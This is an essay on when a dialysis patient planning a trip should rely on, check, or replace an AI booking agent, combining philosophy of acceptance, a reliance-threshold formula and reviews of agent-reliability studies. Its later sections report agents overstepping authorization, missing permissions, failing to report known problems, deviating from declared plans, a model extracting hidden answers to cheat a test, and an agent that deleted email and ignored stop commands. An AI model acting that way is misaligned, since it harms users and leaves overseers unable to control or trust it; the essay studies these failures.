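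Mark Kaplan, who is sympathetic to Bayesianism, defends acceptance differently in *Decision Theory as Philosophy* (1996). In his sense, a person accepts a claim if she would assert it were her only aim to tell the truth about the matter. High confidence isn't enough. Someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery is almost certain that it will lose but may be unwilling to say flatly that it will. Kaplan thinks people need acceptance because degrees of confidence alone don't let them put claims forward, defend them and criticize one another's. Ross and Schroeder make the related point that a person who gave a false claim a probability of 99% can protest that she never took a stand on it. Likewise, an agent that reports "booked" is wrong if there is no booking, but one that reports "99% likely" can say it never claimed there was one. Kaplan still thinks people should decide what to do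 using probabilities and utilities. Ruth could accept in his sense that the clinic expects her and still refuse to plan on it, so his defense doesn't show that planners need a reliability premise.

*Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz, 2022) offers something closer to what they need. Few users could put an exact number on the chance that an agent got a booking wrong. The patient might say only that it is between 1% and 10%, and she can't calculate an expected loss from a range. Building on work by Sarah Moss, Lennertz suggests that in such cases a person accepts a precise probability for the purpose of deciding. The patient could plan on 10% without believing that figure is true, much as Bratman plans on the top price.

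A pair of bets from Adam Elga shows why this freedom needs limits. One bet wins $15 if tomorrow is dry and loses $10 if it rains. The other wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it is dry. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But someone who puts the chance of rain between 10% and 80% could turn both down by assuming 80% for the first bet and 10% for the second. Lennertz considers such rapid switching irrational because it leaves a person too divided to deliberate. A patient does something similar if she assumes 1% when deciding not to phone the clinic, which could resolve her doubt, and 10% when deciding to pay extra for refundable flights.

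Lennertz also usually requires the number to fall within the person's range. Even so, a cautious planner can count the same danger twice. She picks 10% because a missed session would be so serious, then multiplies it by that same seriousness. She can defend 10% as a safeguard against her own ignorance, but she should remember why she chose it and not quote it later as her estimate of how often the agent fails.

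### Hotels and dialysis on the same trip

The hotels and the dialysis sessions belong to one plan, and Bratman requires a person's plans to be consistent with one another and with her beliefs. He allows her to accept inconsistent things in different contexts, but a single trip looks like a single context, so it is unclear whether the patient can assume that the agent is reliable for the hotels while refusing to assume it for the clinics.

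She can accept that the agent booked the hotels correctly while leaving open whether it booked the clinics correctly, since the first claim can be true even if the second is false. Planning as though the Lisbon clinic had fallen through is harder. The agent chose her hotel because it is ten minutes' walk from that clinic, so if she has to use another clinic, the hotel may be in the wrong part of the city. She can't easily confine a pessimistic assumption to one part of the plan, because it affects everything that depends on it.

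A single claim can also affect two decisions with different stakes. *Pragmatic encroachment and the threshold problem* raises this as a problem for theories of knowledge. For instance, Dev's hotel booking affects both his choice of restaurants and his ride to the Porto clinic. As long as he is deciding about both, the ride should determine how sure he needs to be of the booking, because he can't sensibly rely on the booking and doubt it within one decision. A quick message to the hotel can confirm it for both purposes.

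Small risks add up too. If each of the nine sessions has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 17%. The patient might reasonably take any single session for granted when choosing where to have lunch that day, but not all nine when deciding whether to fly. Encroachment theorists face a version of this problem. Anderson and Hawthorne argue that a standard model of encroachment conflicts with the principle that people know whatever they correctly deduce from what they know. The patient can address the problem by asking about her treatment as a whole before leaving, instead of approving the sessions one by one.

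### When delay is the costlier error

The argument that some errors do more harm than others doesn't always favor checking. Suppose the patient's Lisbon session has fallen through, she is three days past her last treatment, and she feels weak. The agent reports that a hospital across town has a machine free if she arrives within half an hour. Checking would use up most of that time. If the report is wrong, she has taken a taxi to a hospital, which is a good place for her to be in her condition. If it is right and she stays to check, she may lose the machine. Wrongly doubting the agent would be worse here than wrongly relying on it, so she should take its report as given and go.

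This case favors Bratman over the view that belief is just enough confidence to act on. Going can be the right choice even if the patient thinks there is only a 40% chance that the machine is still free. On that view, she could then count as believing that the machine is free while thinking that it probably isn't. Weatherson's early version of the view avoids this by requiring more than 50% confidence, but Ross and Schroeder object that barely more than 50% would then be enough for belief in claims that have no bearing on any decision. Bratman can say that she takes the machine's availability for granted without believing that it is free.

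Booking sites have long told customers that only one room is left, and an agent that passes on such messages can make a decision seem urgent when it isn't. The patient should take the agent's word about a deadline only if she has some reason to think the deadline is real.

### Losses that fall on other people

Sarah gives her nephew the tuna to protect him, and a mistake would harm her in a different way than it would harm him. So far, the stakes have included whatever the planner cares about. But someone planning selfishly might consider an error minor only because another person would bear the harm. For example, if the agent holds places at two Lisbon clinics, it protects its own patient by keeping a place from another patient.

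Philosophers of science have discussed such losses as inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must judge the evidence strong enough, and that this judgment should depend on how bad a mistake would be. A toxic drug could kill people, most of them strangers to her, so she should demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

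Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others, who may face very different stakes. Rudner had anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a hypothesis as 95% probable has to accept that 95% is the right figure, and she could be wrong about that too. Lennertz's patient is in the same position when she settles on 10%. Rudner's answer works well against anyone who thinks that assigning a probability requires no judgment, but less well where the evidence, such as a long record of similar cases, narrows the probability to a small range.

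Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), extended Rudner's argument to choices scientists make before they test a hypothesis. In studies of the chemical dioxin, pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of rat liver showed tumors. Pathologists who are quicker to see tumors raise more false alarms but miss fewer dangers, so their judgments partly set the balance between these errors before anyone calculates a risk.

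An AI agent makes a comparable choice when it reads a clinic's ambiguous email and decides whether to record the session as confirmed. If its developers have tuned it to finish tasks without bothering users, it may count too many such emails as confirmations. The patient suffers the consequences of that error, and she won't know the agent made a choice unless it shows her the email.

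## How unequal costs of error set the standard for relying on a plan

Ruth phones the clinics, but she could also phone the hotels, the train company and the restaurants, since mistakes there would matter too. To decide which calls to make, she has to compare the effort each check takes with the loss it is likely to prevent.

### The reliance threshold

Let q be the chance that the agent has made a serious error in a booking, and L the loss if the patient travels on that booking without noticing the error. Checking a booking means a loss of c, mostly in time. The check finds a share d of the errors, and repairing each error it finds means a further loss of r.

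If she relies on the booking unchecked, her expected cost, meaning the average over many such bookings, is qL. If she checks, she pays c every time. She still suffers the loss when the check misses an error, which adds q(1 − d)L, and she pays for a repair when it finds one, which adds qdr. Checking is therefore cheaper when

c + q(1 − d)L + qdr < qL

which rearranges to

q > c / (d(L − r)).

The right-hand side is the reliance threshold. If the probability of a serious error is above this threshold, she should check the plan before using it. The denominator is the average amount a check saves when the plan contains an error.

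Suppose a check costs $60, for about an hour of phoning, and finds 80% of errors. A botched hotel booking costs the patient $200 if she discovers it on arrival and $20 if she fixes it beforehand. She should check hotel bookings only if the agent gets more than 60 / (0.8 × 180), or about 42%, of them wrong. A botched dialysis booking costs $50,000 if missed and $500 if fixed beforehand, so the threshold is 60 / (0.8 × 49,500), or about 0.15%, which is roughly one booking in 660. If one call to the Lisbon clinic can confirm all six sessions there, the cost per session falls to $10 and the threshold to about 0.025%.

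The $50,000 is a rough figure, but it has some basis in data on missed dialysis sessions. Fotheringham, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Hospitalization and mortality following non-attendance for hemodialysis*, analyzed 3.8 million sessions in 15 European countries. In the two or three days between a missed session and the next one, patients died at a rate of 51.9 per 100 patient-years, against 4.86 for those who had attended. That is an extra risk of death of roughly 0.26% to 0.39% per missed session. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $14.2 million, so the expected loss per missed session is $37,000 to $55,000, excluding hospital bills.

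The true loss could well be lower, because some patients who skip a session are probably already unwell, although Fotheringham and colleagues left out those who died or entered the hospital that day. A patient whose booking fails may also find a machine elsewhere. Missing the first session after the weekly two-day break carried about twice the risk of death of missing the middle one. If she has time to ask about only one session a week, it should be the one after the break.

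### Checking, not checking and doing it oneself

Suppose the agent gets 1% of dialysis bookings wrong. Relying on a booking without checking it costs $500 on average. Checking it costs $60 for the call, plus an average of $100 for errors the call misses and $4 for repairs, or $164 in total.

The patient could also make the booking herself, as many patients do now. King's College Hospital's *Dialysis Away from Base* (2025) makes patients or their families responsible for finding a clinic and securing the sessions. If booking takes $300 worth of effort and she gets 3% of bookings wrong, each booking costs her $1,800 on average. Compared with checking, over-reliance therefore costs $336 more and refusing to use the agent costs $1,636 more.

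The comparison is a little unfair to her because she could check her own booking too. That would lower her cost to $672, still about four times the cost of using the agent and checking its booking. If the agent's error rate were above about 6%, she would do better to book the session herself and then check it.

There are therefore two thresholds. She should rely on the agent below 0.15%, check its work between 0.15% and 6%, and take over above 6%. Doctors have long used a similar scheme. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived one probability of disease below which a doctor should withhold treatment and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without further tests, so testing makes sense only between the two. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied the idea to software agents. His program LookOut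 read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar. LookOut had to estimate what the user wanted, whereas the patient has to judge whether the agent did what she wanted.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves a similar result for AI systems that can run a quick, unreliable check before a thorough one that takes more resources. The best policy is to accept answers that score high on the quick check, reject those that score low, and use the thorough check for the rest. If the thorough check takes too many resources, the best policy is to accept or reject every answer on the quick check alone. The patient's quick check might be to look at the clinic's email.

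The formula also shows when to stop checking. After one call, about 0.2% of bookings still contain an error, which is just above the threshold. A second check, if independent and equally good, lowers the average cost from $164 to about $145 and leaves an error in only 0.04% of bookings, too few to justify a third.

These calculations treat a check as pass or fail, but the answer may be uncertain, as when a receptionist says, "I think you're on the list." Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that the doctors' model makes the same simplification and so recommends too little testing. Many medical tests give graded results, which are more useful when the doctor can choose a cutoff to suit each patient. Likewise, the patient can accept "I think so" about a restaurant but keep asking about dialysis.

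### Checks that spoil a good plan

The checks discussed so far only take time, but a check can also do harm. If the clinic misspelled her name, the patient might phone, hear that she isn't on the list, and give up a place she still has.

Needless repairs raise the threshold only slightly. If 5% of checks on sound bookings led her to spend another $500, it would rise from 0.15% to 0.21%. A check does much more harm if it turns a sound booking into a missed session. Checking saves $336 per booking, but ruining about one sound booking in 150 would wipe out that saving. Users do sometimes make an agent's plan worse by editing it. She can reduce this risk by keeping the old booking until she has a new one in writing.

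Automated checks can also reject sound work. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyzes agents that try again until a check accepts the result. If 1% of attempts are wrong, and the check accepts a fifth of those and rejects 5% of the sound ones, about 0.2% of accepted results are wrong. The needless rejections add only about 5% more attempts. Those extra attempts matter little when an agent is rewriting a paragraph, but a booking rejected by mistake may no longer be available on the second attempt.

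### Checkers who miss what the agent misses

The assumption that a check finds 80% of errors matters a great deal, and the best-known evidence against it comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. The radiologists did some readings with an AI system's estimates of how likely various conditions were, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. A panel of five specialists supplied the reference diagnoses.

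The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its estimates didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the AI's estimates made their readings more accurate when it gave a condition a probability near zero, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. Even in the cases where it helped them, the AI was more accurate alone. The radiologists did become more accurate when they saw the clinical history, which the AI was not given.

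Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight, and they treated those estimates as independent of their own readings, though both came from the same X-ray. If a radiologist finds a shadow doubtful and the AI does too, the AI's agreement is weaker evidence than she thinks.

As with the hotels and the clinics, the right amount of human work in reading X-rays depends on the cost of an error. Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should read each X-ray for one condition, a cloudy area in the lung, if a radiologist's time costs about $10 a patient. They found that the AI should handle almost every case alone when a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100. At far higher costs, humans should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate.

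The AI in this experiment was an image classifier from 2019, not an agent, and its accuracy is no guide to that of today's systems. Combining two readings of the same evidence is difficult regardless of the classifier's age, though better training might make it easier.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses data on one clinician to illustrate a model of when workers delegate and check. On 38 chest X-rays, the clinician alone got every condition right in 44.7% of cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5%. Under the model, these results imply that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. One clinician's results are limited evidence, but catching so few errors would raise the patient's threshold for checking from an error rate of 0.15% to about 1.3%. At an error rate of 1%, checking would cost $514 and not checking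 would cost $500.

How many errors the patient finds therefore depends on where she looks. The agent's itinerary may repeat its mistakes. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) includes a small study of commercial agents in which the most common error was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. In one case, the agent logged a click on July 4 while the screen showed July 9. Rereading the log would not have revealed the error. A phone call to the clinic gives the patient new information, as the clinical history did for the radiologists.

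Asking more AI systems has the same weakness if they tend to fail together. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine AI workers who vote on an answer. In its harshest scenario, each worker is normally wrong 20% of the time, but one time in ten something misleads them all and each is wrong 90% of the time. Even a unanimous vote is then wrong about 24% of the time. Adding a checker who is wrong 2% of the time, whether or not the workers are misled, would cut the error rate to 2%. With a checker who is always wrong when the workers are misled, it would be about 26%.

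### Steps that can be undone, and deadlines

Free cancellation lets the patient fix a hotel booking error cheaply, but only if she checks the booking and notices the error in time to cancel.

An early mistake also takes more work to repair as later steps build on it. Zhou and colleagues built a scheduler that chooses when an agent should stop for the user's confirmation, and tested it with 48 people supervising simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants finished 13.5% faster with the scheduler than with a single check at the end. The gain was about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, the extra stops made participants 4.5% slower.

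Those savings are all in time, and any step that went wrong in the experiment could be redone. A late error on the dialysis trip might be the worst, because she would have no time to fix it. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. With a threshold of 0.15%, the formula leads to much the same recommendation for the clinics.

Clinics' deadlines are another reason to check early. University Hospitals Birmingham's *Dialysis on holiday* advises giving ideally two to three months' notice. For trips within the UK, it recommends arranging dialysis before paying for the holiday, since places may be limited. A patient who needs a replacement may also have to use a private clinic and pay the full cost, which Kidney Care UK's *Dialysis Away from Base (DAFB)* warns can be extremely high. Suppose that by the day before departure, finding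 another place costs $40,000 on average, counting the chance that there is none. At an error rate of 1%, a call that day would save only $20, compared with $336 three months earlier.

But an early check can't catch errors made after it. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a chain of AI steps in which a check catches errors passed down from earlier steps but not new ones. When most errors are new, even a perfect check has limited value. If the agent moves a flight after the patient has phoned the clinic, she has to ask the clinic again about any session the change affects.

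Waiting for an answer can also cost money. If there is a 2% chance that the flights sell out while she waits, and replacing them would cost $3,000, the expected cost of the check rises from $60 to $120 and the threshold doubles to 0.3%. The 1% error rate is still well above that, so she should usually wait.

### When the error rate is uncertain

The patient doesn't know the agent's exact error rate, q. For a single booking, this uncertainty doesn't change her expected cost as long as the rate averages 1%, because the expected cost is proportional to q. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, relying on the agent costs her $500 on average, the same as if she knew the rate was 1%.

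She may not need an average either. Suppose that in the earlier example she knew only that the chance of error was between 1% and 10%. That whole range is above the clinics' threshold and below the hotels', so she should phone the clinics but not the hotels. She still couldn't tell whether to take over the dialysis bookings, because that depends on whether the chance of error is above 6%.

Uncertainty also makes a first check more useful, because its result is evidence about other bookings too. If she phones Lisbon and learns that the agent mistook an automatic reply for a confirmation, she should expect the same mistake in Porto. Six confirmed sessions are encouraging but weaker evidence, because she would need about 2,000 bookings in a row without an error to be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 0.15%.

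### Losses she can't recover from

In terms of average loss, a 1% chance of losing $50,000 is no worse than a certain loss of $500. Many people would consider it worse, especially if the larger loss could mean death. The government's $14.2 million figure is a value for small changes in the risk of death, and few people would accept that sum in exchange for dying.

A patient who cares only about avoiding disaster should still use the agent and phone the clinic to check its booking, because that option is the least likely to leave an error. The chance of an error is 3% if she books a session herself without checking, 1% if the agent books and she doesn't check, 0.6% if she books and then checks, and 0.2% if she checks the agent's booking. Comparing these chances is more useful than treating death as infinitely bad. If death counted as infinitely bad, the threshold would drop to zero and no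 number of checks would be enough, but booking the sessions herself would be infinitely bad too, because she also makes mistakes.

Risk across the whole trip may matter more to her than risk per booking. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of nine unchecked sessions is wrong is almost 9%, and checking reduces it to about 1.8%. If that is still too high, she can have further checks done, even if they aren't worthwhile on average, or stay at home.

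### One error in thousands of trips

A flaw in an agent may affect all the patients who use it. Suppose the agent misreads the automatic reply that a large chain of clinics sends to everyone. Hundreds of patients could then discover in the same week that they have no place and look for one at the same few hospitals. The $500 repair cost applies only if another place is available.

The agent's developer can test for such a flaw once for everyone. If a test costs $60,000 and finds the flaw 80% of the time, and the flaw would affect 10,000 dialysis bookings, the test is worth running if the chance that the flaw exists is at least 0.015%. This threshold is a tenth of the patient's, although the test costs a thousand times as much as a phone call, because the test covers 10,000 bookings instead of one.

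Whether the developer runs a check depends on who bears the loss. Huang and colleagues prove that workers with accurate beliefs may delegate too much and check too little from their institution's point of view, because the institution loses more when the work goes wrong. The same could happen to a patient who pays an assistant to supervise the agent. If a failed booking costs the assistant $2,000 in lost business, and the assistant pays for checks and repairs, checking is worthwhile for the assistant only when the error rate is above 5%. For the patient, the threshold is 0.15%. At an error rate of 1%, the assistant therefore has no financial reason to phone to check the booking, even though the patient would benefit from the call.

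### If the numbers are wrong by a factor of ten

Nobody planning a holiday knows these five numbers, and a precise-looking threshold could give a patient false confidence. One way to see how much this matters is to change each number tenfold and leave the others alone. For one dialysis booking, the results are:

| Assumption | Threshold | Average cost unchecked | Average cost checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
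| Original numbers | 0.15% | $500 | $164 |
| Loss is $5,000 | 1.7% | $50 | $74 |
| Loss is $500,000 | 0.015% | $5,000 | $1,064 |
| Error rate is 0.1% | 0.15% | $50 | $70 |
| Error rate is 10% | 0.15% | $5,000 | $1,100 |
| Check costs $600 | 1.5% | $500 | $704 |
| Check finds 8% of errors | 1.5% | $500 | $520 |
| Repair costs $5,000 | 0.17% | $500 | $200 |

Checking the clinics is no longer worthwhile if the loss or the error rate is a tenth of the original figure, if the check costs ten times as much, or if it finds a tenth as many errors. But in three of those four cases, the patient who checks anyway wastes only about $20. The exception is a check that costs $600, which she would notice because the phone calls would take ten hours. If the loss or the error rate is ten times what she thought, failing to check costs her almost $4,000. Phoning is therefore safer when she can't tell which case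 she is in.

The advice about hotels is less sensitive to errors in the estimates. With a 1% error rate, spending an hour checking a hotel isn't worth it even if one of the numbers is off by a factor of ten. The answer changes only if two are off by that much, such as a loss of $2,000 and a check that costs $6. The decision about which to check first is even less sensitive. The hotels' threshold is about 275 times the clinics', so she should still phone the clinics first even if she has overestimated the loss from a missed session tenfold and underestimated the loss from a bad hotel tenfold.

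Whether she should use the agent or do the work herself depends mostly on the agent's error rate. Using the agent and checking its work is still better than booking and checking herself if any one of her own error rate, the effort of booking or the loss is a tenth of what she assumed. But if the agent is wrong 10% of the time instead of 1%, she should make the dialysis bookings herself.

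## What it takes to show that an agent is reliable

The case for phoning the clinics assumed that the agent gets 1% of dialysis bookings wrong, but that figure was invented. To find the real error rate, the patient would first have to decide what counts as a wrong booking. "The agent is reliable" combines several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

On the Portugal trip, the agent could make a poor plan, with a late flight the night before an early session. It could make a good plan and then not follow it. It could follow the plan but also do something she never authorized, such as sending her full medical history to six clinics. It could stay within its authority and still choose a hotel at the top of a steep hill, because she didn't think to mention that she can barely walk after treatment. Or it could fail in any of these ways and not tell her.

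### Making a plan and following it

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three language models on four benchmarks that involved using websites, repairing software and doing simulated household chores. In one version of the experiment, the model chose a type of plan, wrote the plan out and passed it to an ordinary control program that takes one action at a time. The agent could consult the plan but didn't have to follow it. Another program then checked whether the agent's actions included the declared steps in the declared order, ignoring any extra actions in between.

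The agents kept to their plans in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. They did so more than half the time in only two of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. They followed longer plans less often. On the household chores, the model Gemma-4-26B followed 92% of its shortest plans but only 5% of those with six or seven steps. In every combination, the agents followed fewer than a third of plans with more than ten steps, and the dialysis trip needs far more than ten.

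Oota and colleagues then built a separate control program for each type of plan that enforced the plan's structure. The success rate rose from 48% to 92% on the household chores and from 36% to 44% on the software repairs. The larger gain may not carry over to travel. The type of plan that worked best on the chores has the agent carry out several candidate plans in full and keep the best result. This is harmless in a simulated kitchen, but an agent booking travel would have to pay for several sets of flights. None of the three models is among today's strongest, and better ones may follow their plans more closely.

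An agent is sometimes right to depart from a plan. If the Porto clinic turns out to be full, for example, it should look for another. But these results give a patient reason to doubt that she knows what the agent will do, even after she has read and approved its plan.

Following a plan helps little if the plan is bad. Oota and colleagues also ran every type of plan on every task, so they could compare each model's choices with the alternatives. On every benchmark, each model would have done better by always using the single best type of plan than by choosing a type for each task. This is evidence only about the form of plans. The experiment didn't test whether a model would notice a problem in a plan's content, such as a flight that lands too late for dialysis.

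### Staying within authority

An agent can also finish a job by doing things its user never allowed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases of this and expanded them into 286 test tasks in ten areas, including travel and healthcare. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions the user has not authorized. The agent can always take those actions but never needs them to finish. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix.

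The study covered 6,864 runs of four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. The agents overstepped their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents finished 92% of the tasks, but there was zero correlation between how many tasks a combination finished and how well it stayed within its authority.

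Agents also weren't reliably more careful when more was at stake. They overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorized action would do direct harm and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. So the patient can't assume that an agent will take extra care with her treatment just because a mistake would be dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues started from cases in which agents had already overstepped, and they put some pressure to overstep into every task, so the 19.2% is not the chance that an agent will overstep on an ordinary errand. But they counted only the actions they had listed beforehand, so agents may have overstepped in other ways. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, while arranging dialysis abroad can take weeks of emails. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often, though this doesn't prove that consulting was the reason.

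*BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act as advocates for patients, resembles the dialysis trip more closely. Some agents scheduled care without the patient's permission, and some sent out appointment details before the clinic had confirmed them. Ignorance of the rules explains only part of this, since agents breached a permission in 29% of the runs in which they had read the guidance on consent, compared with 39% of those in which they hadn't. In seven of the harder scenarios, agents achieved every required outcome in 52 runs, which would all have counted as successes if judged only on whether the appointments existed. All 52 failed the strict test, because each scenario contained a permission that almost every agent missed.

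### Unstated preferences and unreported failures

Zhang and colleagues could write down what each user had authorized, but people rarely write down everything they want. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an Asian student who asked an image program to make her headshot look more professional. It lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. She had not told it to leave her race alone, and few people would think to. Respecting unstated preferences is the hardest part of reliability to test, because a researcher has to guess what those preferences will be. They also differ between users, so the same hill could ruin the trip for the dialysis patient and attract another traveler to the hotel.

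One alternative is to study what users say went wrong. Mittal and colleagues sorted users' complaints about agents into 23 categories in seven groups, a taxonomy they call MANDATE. They drew on 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them about programming or AI. A language model classified the posts and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them. The failures include exceeding the authority a user gave, misreporting what the agent did, and using up time and money without making progress. Mittal and colleagues left out cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task, because they were studying how agents conduct themselves.

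These counts can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the people on Reddit delegated without incident, and the classifier missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a sample. The taxonomy is more useful as a list of things to look for. When Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users concrete scenarios, one of the most commonly encountered failures was an agent running on without making progress. The fewest users had encountered exposure of sensitive information. Users often didn't remember failures until a scenario reminded them, so the patient should be a little less sure of her memory that the last trip went perfectly.

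Agents don't always tell people about problems they have seen. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in an organization, records 532 failed checks in which an agent saw a fault, a conflict or a decision but never told the person who had to act on it. In another 573, the agent waited past a deadline it knew about, sometimes for an update it had promised to send. In 205 more, it acted on a record without checking it against other information. Because these are counts of failed checks, they show which failures are more common than others but not how often agents fail.

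Honest reporting could make up for a good deal of unreliability elsewhere. Suppose the agent gets 1% of dialysis bookings wrong but tells the patient about 90% of those errors in time to fix them. Unreported errors then affect only 0.1% of bookings, below the 0.15% threshold for phoning a clinic. An agent that made half as many errors but reported none would leave her with five times as many unreported errors.

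### Success half the time

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, from the research organization METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours.

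That figure shows remarkable progress in AI, but it describes tasks on which the agent fails half the time. The horizon is much shorter at higher standards of reliability. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) collects figures that put the horizon of GPT-5, a model from 2025, at 2 hours and 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80%. Its odds of success rose from 1:1 to 4:1 when the tasks became about five and a half times shorter. If the same curve continued, odds of 99:1 would require tasks of about half a minute. A model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success and a curve of the same shape would reach 99% at about six minutes, and 99.85%, the standard for the dialysis bookings, at about half a minute.

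METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks or a different choice of method would change the result too much. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modeling mistake shortened even the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The extrapolation above is even less reliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, so the true curve has a bend that METR's simple curve leaves out.

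A 50% success rate can also mislead about any single task. Among tasks of roughly the length that GPT-5 completed half the time, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user whose task is in the group that failed in every run gains nothing by trying again, and she can't tell from the average which group her task is in.

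An agent's reliability depends on the kind of work as well as its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks. Agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, but the rate was 79% for those that involved checking on a model's training and only about a quarter for those that involved complex programming for running a model. METR's tasks also have clear goals that a computer can score. Models did worse on the tasks in its November tests that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding whether a vague email from a clinic amounts to a promise is more like these judgment tasks.

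An agent can sometimes pass an automatically scored test without doing the task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR concluded that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

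### Twenty steps and 2,000 runs

In a plan with many steps, each step has to be more reliable than the plan as a whole. If a trip has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the agent will get all 20 right about 82% of the time (0.99^20). To get the whole trip right 99% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent. Some agents notice and fix their own mistakes, which makes the 82% too pessimistic, while a misread date can make every later step wrong. Errors also cluster in particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran each of 720 agent-task pairings three times. The agent finished the task without overstepping in 75.7% of runs. If the runs had been independent, it would have done so all three times in about 43% of pairings, but it did so in 63.6%. Repeating one task is therefore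 a poor way to learn how an agent will do on others, because the agent may always get that task right.

In the earlier example, the patient needed about 2,000 sound bookings in a row to be reasonably sure that the agent's error rate was below 0.15%. If the true rate were exactly 0.15%, the chance of n bookings in a row without an error would be 0.9985 to the power n, which falls below 5% when n reaches about 2,000. An error-free record of that length rules out any higher rate with 95% confidence, provided the bookings are comparable. Dividing three by the error rate gives roughly the number of bookings needed. If the record contains one error, she needs about 3,160.

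Small samples rule out very little. Some tests in *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a study of agents that exceed their authority, had only ten runs, and the paper warns that no failures in ten runs is compatible with a failure rate of about 26%. Ruth has taken four trips with her agent. If each trip had nine sessions and no session went wrong, her 36 sessions rule out only error rates above 8%. Even that limit is too optimistic, because one misunderstanding can affect every session on a trip. If we count trips instead of sessions, four trips without a failure are compatible with an agent that botches half of all trips.

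At nine sessions a trip, 2,000 bookings would take her more than 220 trips. Only a developer or another organization that pools many users' records could collect that many. It would also have to find out what happened to each booking, since one that drew no complaint may still contain an error. If auditors catch only 80% of errors, the organization would need about 2,500 bookings.

The 95% standard is stricter than her decision requires, because the decision depends only on her average estimate of the error rate. If she began by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, about 665 sound bookings in a row would bring that average down to 0.15%. She would need fewer if she had good reasons to expect a low rate from the start, but still more than one traveler could collect. She cares about whether this booking is sound, and she can find that out by calling the Lisbon clinic.

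### Which past runs count

All of these calculations assume that the past bookings are comparable to the next one. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had an open-source agent called OpenClaw work on a test inbox for weeks, and it behaved well. On February 23, 2026, she gave it access to her real email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. It began deleting messages and kept going after she told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to her computer.

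The real inbox was much bigger than the test one. The agent apparently had to condense the mail to fit it into the model's working memory, and lost her rule about waiting for approval in the process. Her weeks of testing were good evidence about small inboxes, but more weeks on the same test inbox would not have revealed this failure, because its cause was never present there. Yue called it a rookie mistake, but it is easy to make because the task looked the same to the user.

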